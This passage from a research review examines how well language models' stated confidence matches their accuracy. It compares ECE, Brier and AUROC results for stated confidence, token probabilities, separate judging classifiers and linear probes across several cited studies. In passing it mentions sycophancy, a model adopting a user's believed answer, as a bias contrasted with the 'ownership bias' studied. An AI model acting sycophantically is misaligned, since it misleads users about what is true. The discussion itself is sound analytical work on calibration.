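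The researchers call this an ownership bias, but "own" here means only that the answer appears in the model's turn. They placed all four options there, including the ones the model would never have chosen. Their percentage and phrase prompts also use "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which could contribute to the difference. They contrast the result with sycophancy, but their user never claims to believe the answer, so a model could show both biases.

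ECE could have fallen without the models becoming much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because three of every four options were wrong and anything that lowered confidence across the board would help. Giving every option 25% would produce a Brier score of 0.188. With the answer in the user's message, the average Brier scores were 0.208 for true or false, 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only phrases did better, and only slightly. The clear exception was Qwen3, whose two versions' Brier scores fell from 0.48 and 0.49 to about 0.06 with phrases, which requires separating right options from wrong ones well. Those models still had the information after training, but the usual way of asking didn't reveal it.

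### A separate model that judges the answers

A developer can also train a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are right. This requires answers marked right or wrong, but it doesn't matter what kind of feedback trained the first model. Damani and colleagues tested this on their correctness-trained Qwen2.5-7B by training two classifiers, each starting from a full copy of the pre-trained model. Each classifier read a question and its worked solution and output the probability that the solution was correct. One was trained with cross-entropy and the other with squared error, both proper scoring rules. They also trained a linear probe on the first model's final-layer activations.

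| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-trained model, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-trained model, answer tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Classifier, cross-entropy | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Classifier, squared error | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
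| RLCR model, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The classifiers did nearly as well on the kind of question they were trained on as RLCR, which builds the same aim into training. They lost much of their advantage on other datasets, where their Brier scores were 0.27 and 0.32, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. Always stating 54% confidence, the model's average accuracy, would have scored a better 0.25. The classifiers also require a second model as large as the first, both in training and every time the system answers a question.

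The average probability of the answer's tokens had the best AUROC on HotpotQA and requires no extra training. Its ECE was very high, but a rescaling fitted on labelled questions can fix that. The comparison doesn't include the rescaled probabilities, which may rival the classifiers with less training.

Damani and colleagues' probe found very little, but Huang and colleagues had more success with similar ones. They trained linear probes on Mistral's activations to separate 2,000 right answers from 2,000 wrong ones, all of them confident. At the last layer they tested, AUROC was 0.81 before preference training and 0.80 after ten epochs of ordinary DPO, so preference training appears to have left the information in place. However, it is unclear where some of the wrong answers came from. The starting model made only 1,615 high-confidence errors on the test questions, so at least some of the 2,000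 must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from another version of the model. A probe could also score well by learning which kinds of question are hard.

The gap between 0.55 and 0.80 may reflect a difference in tasks rather than the difference between correctness rewards and preference feedback. One probe was tested on answers that depended on paragraphs in the prompt, some of them missing, and the other on facts recalled from memory. Training the same probe on the same questions, with Tulu 3's activations from before and after its RLVR stage, would remove the difference in tasks.
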